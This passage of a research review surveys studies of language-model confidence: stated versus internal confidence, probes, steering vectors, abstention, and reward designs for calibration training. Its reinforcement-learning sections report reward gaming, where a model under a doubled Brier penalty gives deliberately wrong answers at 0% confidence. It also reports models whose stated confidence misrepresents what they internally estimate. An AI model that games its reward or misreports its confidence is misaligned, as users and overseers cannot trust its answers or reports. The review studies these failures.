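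The same contrast appears in a model that answers questions about images. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B on 100 photographs of food, with four possible names for each, then repeated the test with six kinds of damage to the photographs, such as blur and glare, at three strengths. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout.

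On clean photographs, AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for average token probability, but accuracy was 99%, so both figures depend on about one error. The results are more reliable under strong glare, where accuracy was 87% and AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for average token probability. A second model, SmolVLM, rarely stated a number for its confidence.

Token probability was also unreliable for the darkest photographs. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the rate expected from guessing, while its average token probability fell by only 0.06. AUROC was 0.62 for token probability and 0.68 for stated confidence. Internal confidence also barely changed for satellite images under thick cloud. A model that accurately reported its internal confidence would therefore still have misled its user.

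### Words, refusals and numbers

A model's stated confidence also depends on the form in which it has to answer. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, so the model should answer that it might be in the blue one. When the facts left the question open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

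The researchers then looked for the cause with a transcoder, a tool that breaks a layer's computation into many separate features. They found a small group of features that pushed the model towards words such as "might". On questions the model had handled correctly, suppressing the 20 strongest of these cut the share of suitably uncertain answers from 99% to zero. Suppressing the features most specific to certainty changed nothing. The model therefore seems to use confident wording by default, unless the uncertainty features override it.

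Strengthening the same 20 features corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 overconfident scores. The stated score was evidently much less sensitive to this internal signal than the wording was. This may partly be because the researchers asked for a score without an answer. A model could give a 5 because it was certain that the question had no definite answer. The researchers also tested only one small model, without step-by-step reasoning, and strengthened the features only in cases they already knew to be errors.

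Hedging words do not always signal doubt either. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model only on Classical Chinese, with no instruction tuning. Its perplexity, which is higher for text to which the model assigns lower probability, was 2.4 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. Yet phrases such as "I do not know" appeared more often in replies to familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than in replies to unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Classical writers often used these phrases to show humility before a detailed answer, and the model had apparently learned the custom. The difference in hedging is only suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of one training run.

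### Nearly orthogonal directions

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of the gap. Miao and Ungar studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. To measure how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, they sampled 50 answers and took the share that were correct. They trained one probe to predict this share from the model's activations, and another to predict the model's stated confidence.

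In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. But their weight vectors, $w_a$ for accuracy and $w_c$ for confidence, were nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. If the cosine is exactly zero, adding a multiple of $w_c$ to the activations changes the confidence probe's output but not the accuracy probe's.

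Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information needed for honest confidence but fail to read it out. The right angle alone doesn't establish this. Across questions, the correlation between the two readings is

$$\frac{w_a^{\top}\Sigma\,w_c}{\sqrt{(w_a^{\top}\Sigma\,w_a)(w_c^{\top}\Sigma\,w_c)}}$$

where Σ describes how the activations vary together. Suppose there were only two activations and they were always equal. A probe that read the first and a probe that read the second would be at right angles and would still agree perfectly.

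Directions are also often nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 activations per layer and token, so the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.017. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets. This makes a shared direction less likely, but it still doesn't measure how closely the two readings agree from question to question.

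In another test, they compared a prompt for a confidence rating alone with a prompt for both a rating and a solution. They computed one direction from the difference between high- and low-confidence cases and another from the difference between high- and low-accuracy cases. The cosine between these directions reached +0.26 with the first prompt and fell as low as −0.63, in a different layer, with the second.

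They call this the Reasoning Contamination Effect and suggest that the work of solving a problem disturbs the rating. But in their joint prompt for mathematics, they ask for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change must therefore come from the request to solve the problem, not from the written solution.

Their interventions are stronger evidence that the confidence direction affects what the model writes. Varying how much of it they added to the activations moved Llama's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86%. They then set the amount for each question so that the stated confidence would match the accuracy probe's estimate. ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The models can therefore be made to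 state faithful confidence, but they did not do so without the intervention, and an engineer who has the probe could report its estimate directly.

### Where the stated number comes from

Kumaran and colleagues traced the process in a larger model. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a new line, instructions for rating the answer in one of ten classes, and a colon after which the rating would appear. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the new line cannot depend on the later request for a rating. They intervened in four ways:

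1. They added a vector that represented the difference between high- and low-confidence answers. At the new line, this raised or lowered the later rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the new line, there was no effect.
2. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average, which reduced the rating to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the new line alone brought part of the confidence back.
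3. They moved the new line's activations from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one, and the rating fell. Moving them between two high-confidence answers had no such effect.
4. With a shorter prompt, they stopped the final colon from drawing on the new line, which changed about 21% of the ratings. Stopping it from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

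The model apparently evaluated its answer as soon as it finished writing it, then retrieved the result when asked for a rating. The rating was informative, with an AUROC of 0.71, not far below the 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. But it was more than a copy of those probabilities, since several measures based on them together explained only 10% of the variance in the ratings, while the activations at the new line explained 38%.

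These findings are compatible with those of Miao and Ungar, whose models had to rate their chances before writing an answer and so had no answer to evaluate. Timing can't explain the saturation Cacioli found, since those models gave their confidence after answering. Gemma 3 27B is at least three times as large as any of Cacioli's models and had a more detailed prompt, and either difference could matter.

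### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If internal confidence is more than a pattern that probes can detect, it should affect what a model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by asking GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B to answer 1,000 hard multiple-choice factual questions. For each question, they first recorded the model's answer probability, corrected by temperature scaling, and its verbal confidence rating. They then asked the question again with a fifth option, to abstain.

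GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round, when it had to answer. With the fifth option, it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. The answer probability from the first round was the best predictor of when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. At a confidence of 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

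To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers added a vector representing high confidence, or its opposite, to Gemma's activations. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

The experiment shows that this vector controls abstention, but that result follows partly from how the researchers derived the vector. They used questions on which the best answer was either much more probable than abstaining or only slightly more probable, so one would expect the vector to shift the balance between answering and abstaining.

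They also estimated that 67% of the effect came from probability moving from the fifth option to the real answers. Since Gemma always chose its most probable option, that shift is almost the same as the decision. The predictions from the first round are more convincing here because the researchers measured confidence before the model could abstain.

In a final test, they told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold T. If c is GPT-4o's first-round confidence in percent, then, leaving aside a small effect of difficulty, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at

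$$T = 1.80\,c - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold T reached its confidence c. GPT-4o used its confidence, but far too cautiously. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%.

In all four models, verbal confidence ratings were worse than answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But adding the ratings to the answer probabilities improved predictions of when each model would abstain. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. A stated rating therefore contains information about the model's later behaviour that its answer probabilities lack, which would be surprising if the rating were just a habit of phrasing.

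That information need not indicate whether the answer is right. In Gemma, activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in verbal ratings and 58% of the variance in corrected answer probabilities. But a probe trained on the same activations to detect right answers had an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the answer probability. On these questions, there was no sign that the model had a much better internal estimate that it failed to report. Probes on Gemma 3 4B did much better in Cacioli's test, but those questions were easier to find in the training text, or at least more familiar as trivia. The best probes in that test also used activations from after the answer.

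### Wrong scale or lost ranking

The small models that stated confidence of 95% or more on nearly everything had lost most of the ranking, which rescaling cannot restore. Two other studies found mainly a difference of scale, like forecaster C's. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the stated confidence of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's token probabilities with the belief it gave when asked, over 554 choices in an image task. ECE is in percentage points.

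| Model and reading | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model, stated confidence | 0.758 | 9.3 |
| Forecasting model, probe | 0.756 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1, stated belief | 0.648 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4.1, token probability | 0.644 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4.1, token probability after temperature scaling | 0.623 | 15.7 |

The forecasting model's stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones as well as the probe did. The model was overconfident in the upper range, where forecasts it gave 93% confidence were right 70% of the time. On questions from one unfamiliar news source, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell to 0.59, so this separation was less reliable than the main result suggests.

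GPT-4.1's stated belief ranked the answers as well as its raw token probabilities did and was much better calibrated. The token probabilities matched that calibration only after they were rescaled with a temperature of 16.5. Internal signals are therefore not always more reliable than stated ones.

### Larger and newer models

Most of the evidence for a severe gap comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and stated confidence can be much more informative in larger ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of the newer models.

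Part of a good Brier score comes from accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so a constant confidence of 0.827 would have scored 0.143. By the decomposition in the opening section, its actual score requires a resolution of at least 0.04, so its stated confidence did distinguish likely errors from likely successes. Some of this may have been easy, because a quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day, and a model could improve its score considerably just by recognising that type of question.

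Saturation still occurs among the strongest models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated 90–100% confidence in almost all its answers. When the evidence was clean, the 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, and 83% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

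Neither of these studies measured an internal signal, so they cannot show whether the models had better information than their stated confidence reflected. Outside researchers can rarely compare the two. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Comes from Experience* that most of the leading companies' interfaces do not provide token probabilities. Activations are even harder to get.

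Their own method adds information that none of the four readings contains, a record of the confidence the model stated on past tasks and whether it succeeded. For a new task, the method finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates the share that succeeded. It then shows the model past cases, asks for a revised confidence, and averages the two numbers. If a model has stated 90% on such tasks but succeeded in only 60% of them, the method uses the record to correct the stated confidence without changing the model.

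Zhang and colleagues tested the method on nine benchmarks with four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method matched or beat agreement among ten samples on AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons, and it needed only one answer per task. On two further agent tasks, failure was so easy to recognise that simply asking the model worked about as well as any method could.

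## Training language models to report their confidence

Companies can train chat models to state useful confidence, but ordinary tests and rewards encourage guessing instead. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive is why models still state falsehoods confidently after post-training. The argument appeared in Nature in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The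 expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code often has the same flaw, because the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it still got more than half the problems wrong.

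### A penalty that favours the true probability

To train the stated number itself, an engineer can use the Brier score as a penalty, since it is a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1.0. Penalizing the plain distance between q and the outcome would teach the model to exaggerate, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.0.

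Nobody knows p for a single answer. Each training answer is either right or wrong, and the penalties average out over all the cases that the model treats alike, so if it treats every question on a subject alike, the best confidence it can state is its average accuracy on that subject. *ConfTuner* (2025) criticises earlier fine-tuning methods for teaching models to report such averages by assigning one preset confidence to a whole category of questions.

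Such learned hedging can score well. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of geography questions and 30% of questions about record labels, and a test contains equal numbers of each. If the model always states 0.9 confidence for geography and 0.3 for record labels, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.81. But within each subject its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help identify which geography answers are wrong.

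### Learning from repeated answers

One way to get a target for each question is to measure how often the model agrees with itself. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used this procedure:

1. Sample several answers to each training question, and record the most common answer and the share of samples that agree with it.
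2. Use an answer key to find how often answers with a given level of agreement are right. If answers with 80% agreement are right 60% of the time, the target confidence for them is 60%.
3. Add a little random noise to the targets, so that the model doesn't just memorise a few values.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the most common answer followed by the target confidence.

The sampling is needed only for training. Afterwards, the model states its confidence in a single reply.

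They trained GPT-4.1-mini on exam questions, school mathematics and trivia. On new questions of the same kinds, ECE fell by an average of 57 percentage points and AUROC rose by 0.17, while accuracy hardly changed. On the mathematics problems, ECE fell from 75 points to 4, but lowering every confidence score by the same amount would have removed most of that error, because an overconfident model with an ECE of 75 points must get at least three quarters of its answers wrong. AUROC on the same problems rose from 0.53 to 0.76, which is better evidence because a uniform cut would have left it unchanged.

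However, if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the procedure assigns that answer a high confidence target. The answer key in the second step corrects the average for each level of agreement but not the target for an individual question. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, notes that a model needs outside information to tell which of its samples are right.

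### A failed experiment and its rescue

Cacioli tested a related method on Gemma 3 4B, the small model whose stated confidence was near the maximum on almost every trivia question. Before the evaluation, Cacioli registered the hypothesis that fine-tuning would make stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones on 1,000 new trivia questions.

Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and turned the number of right answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Because these targets are based on right answers, they contain more outside information than agreement among the answers alone. The registered plan also kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers.

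The experiment failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, which met the registered decision rule's condition for stopping. The filter probably caused the failure. It had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, so the model trained almost entirely on examples of high confidence.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions.

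| Version | AUROC | Accuracy | Share of answers with near-maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Registered plan, with the filter | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| Later version, without the filter | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |

As a control, Cacioli trained another copy on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled between questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, so practice at writing percentages does not explain the gain.

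The rescued model almost always reported a confidence of either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77.1% of the 95% answers and 22.3% of the 5% answers, so both confidence levels were about 18 points too extreme. Accepting only the confident half would still be useful, since it would cut a user's error rate from 50% to 23%, but the user could not set a stricter threshold.

Training on wrong answers can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because accuracy fell by the same amount with the filter, when every training answer was right. The model's answers changed along with its confidence, so part of the gain in AUROC may have come from errors that were easier to recognise.

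A registered test is stronger evidence because the researcher cannot adjust the method after seeing the result. Cacioli chose the change after seeing the failure, so its success lacks that protection. Cacioli also measured its effect on the same 1,000 questions, with one model and one training run. Still, the change was simple and had a clear rationale, and the effect was large. It is reasonable to conclude that confidence training needs examples of low confidence. It is much less certain how well the method would work on another model, or even in a second run.

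It is also unclear what the model learned. It had answered about 85% of the training questions either correctly every time or incorrectly every time, and Cacioli acknowledges that it may have learned surface features of the two groups. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between surface features and targets. On MMLU, the multiple-subject exam, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, which trivia training is unlikely to explain. The model had also changed how it wrote its answers, and Cacioli had to use a different program to read them.

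### Adding calibration to the reward

Reinforcement learning can grade the stated number along with the answer. The Brier score is not enough by itself, because a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add it to the usual reward for a right answer. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

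$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

If the model states the true probability p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report that probability.

Doubling the Brier penalty changes the expected reward to p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A deliberate error with 0% confidence earns zero, so it becomes the better choice on hard questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues observed this in Qwen 2.5 3B in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). Compared with rewarding correctness alone, doubling the penalty cut accuracy on questions about short texts from 63% to 53% for easy questions and from 21% to 10% for hard ones. It reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems and made little difference on another.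 With the standard penalty, accuracy on most datasets stayed close to the level reached by rewarding correctness alone.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from some questions, which made those questions much harder to answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a number for its confidence. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six datasets not used in this training, including trivia, science and mathematics. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

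| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

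The Brier term made stated confidence far more informative with little loss of accuracy. The written analysis helped, but less than the reward. The model trained with the Brier term but without the analysis had an ECE of 9 points on HotpotQA, whereas asking the ordinarily rewarded model for the same analysis only lowered its ECE from 37 to 34. Results were similar in a second run, on mathematics, where the Brier term lowered ECE from 26 to 10 points and raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, with accuracy at 72.7% compared with 72.9% under ordinary rewards.

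*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the same formula rearranged. On factual questions, ECE fell from 38.3 to 4.9 points and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell to 0.166. Stating a confidence of 0.358 every time would have scored 0.230 at that accuracy, so the model must have learned to tell apart questions it was more and less likely to get right, although it may only have distinguished between whole kinds of question.

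### Successors to the Brier reward

Ma and colleagues report a larger loss of accuracy, having compared methods on five sets of competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B. Training with Damani and colleagues' reward cut the ECE of stated confidence from 37.2 to 13.9 points and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.75. Accuracy was 56.5%, about one point below an ordinarily rewarded model that also had to state its confidence (57.4%) and about four points below one that did not (60.4%).

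Their own method, DCPO, rewards the words of the reasoning and answer only for being right, and the confidence number only for matching its target, so the model cannot gain reward by making a deliberate error. The target is a weighted average of whether this answer was right and the share of eight answers to the same question that were right. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 12.8 points. Without the separate rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 25.8 points. DCPO penalises the plain distance between the confidence number and its target, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper scoring rule. Averaging over eight answers reduces the resulting pull towards extreme numbers, but the theory does not guarantee honest reports.

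*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies another obstacle. Reinforcement learning reinforces replies that score higher than others to the same question. If a model states 95% confidence in every reply, the reward can't favour a lower number because no reply contains one. The paper proves that this clustering weakens the training signal and proposes fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning. During fine-tuning, the model learns confidence from all its replies but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones. Unlike Cacioli's filter, which dropped wrong answers along with their low confidence, this method keeps the low confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps a reward of the same general form and also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

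### The difference from label smoothing

In the earlier example, two answers had a confidence of q = 0.90, but one was right with probability p = 0.95 and the other with p = 0.40. Label smoothing lowered both confidences. The Brier penalty has a slope of 2(q − p), which is −0.10 for the safer answer and 1.00 for the riskier one, so minimizing it raises the first confidence and lowers the second. Unlike smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, a calibration reward depends on whether the answer the model gave is right.

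The model can report different confidence in the two answers only if it can tell them apart. If it can't, its best report for both is their average, 0.675, which gives an expected reward of 0.675², or about 0.46. A model that can distinguish them earns 0.53 on average. The model therefore earns more by using any cue that predicts errors, whether that is an internal signal of doubt, an obscure name in the question or a missing paragraph in the prompt.

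The separate classifier in the HotpotQA experiment relied on such visible cues, since it received the question and the written solution but not the activations of the model that had answered. Its AUROC of 0.66 was close to the 0.69 from the Brier reward, and in the mathematics run it did better, with 0.78 against 0.67. The classifier started from the same pretrained model, so it may have shared some of the answering model's knowledge. Even so, much of the improvement on familiar questions did not require access to the answering model's internal state.

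### Controls for learned hedging

The easiest control is to test on new subjects, because a model that has memorised an average for each subject has none for a new one. After HotpotQA training, the Brier-trained model kept an AUROC of 0.68 on unfamiliar datasets, while the classifier's dropped to 0.58. This is some of the best evidence that the model learned more than a list of subjects. Its confidence values transferred less well than their ranking, with ECE rising from 3 to 21 points. General signs of difficulty, such as a long problem or a rare name, can also carry over to new subjects, so this control doesn't rule out every form of hedging.

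Steyvers and colleagues also found improvements on medical and legal questions, though smaller ones than on familiar subjects. In a less common test, they showed the model two questions and asked which it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on single-question confidence did not reliably improve these comparisons, and training on comparisons did not reliably improve single-question confidence. A model that had learned to read a general internal signal would probably have improved at both. Training on both tasks together produced broader gains. The model may have learned a separate habit for each format, or it may have had a common signal but needed practice at using it in each.

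A stricter control uses questions that match in style but differ in difficulty. "Which label released this album?" can be easy for a famous record and almost impossible for an obscure one. A model that bases its confidence only on the kind of question would state the same confidence for both. Researchers can build many such pairs and compute AUROC within each style, which would reveal the fault in the geography example. A model could still use the record's fame as a cue, so a further step is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did with their probe.

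Ma and colleagues tested a version of DCPO that used only the share of right answers to each question as its target, so it received no reward for telling a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Its AUROC was still 0.87, 0.85 and 0.84 on three mathematics tests, compared with 0.86, 0.91 and 0.95 for the full method. Most of the separation between right and wrong answers can therefore come from recognising which problems are hard. Confidence based on difficulty is more useful than an average for each subject, and a model might produce it using an internal signal, but it wouldn't help a user choose between two answers to the same problem.

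Kumaran and colleagues used a statistical version of the same control in their study of abstention, comparing the effect of confidence with the effects of a question's difficulty and wording. They measured difficulty by having GPT-4o answer each question 20 times with the options in different orders. The same analysis could show whether a trained model's stated confidence helps predict right answers beyond what can be predicted from the question alone.

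Guo, Gu and colleagues looked for evidence inside the network by comparing their model before and after training, at the point where it writes its confidence. Before training, it favoured high numbers for right and wrong answers alike. Afterwards, it shifted towards low numbers for many wrong answers, while its internal representations stayed largely the same. The researchers conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal that was already there, which fits Miao and Ungar's account of a failed readout. However, comparing the two networks can't show which information determines the number, because a model that had learned to react to visible cues might change in the same way.

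Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by taking two questions with nearly identical wording, one that the model answers reliably and one that it doesn't, and moving the activations recorded at the end of one answer into the other. If the stated confidence changes to match the moved activations while the text stays the same, the model is using something it computed about its answer. If the confidence doesn't change, it probably depends on the wording. In the earlier experiment on Gemma 3 27B, the rating followed the activations in swaps of this kind, but that model had received no special confidence training. Running the swaps before and after calibration training would show whether training strengthens the link between activations and stated confidence or teaches the model to rely on the question's appearance.
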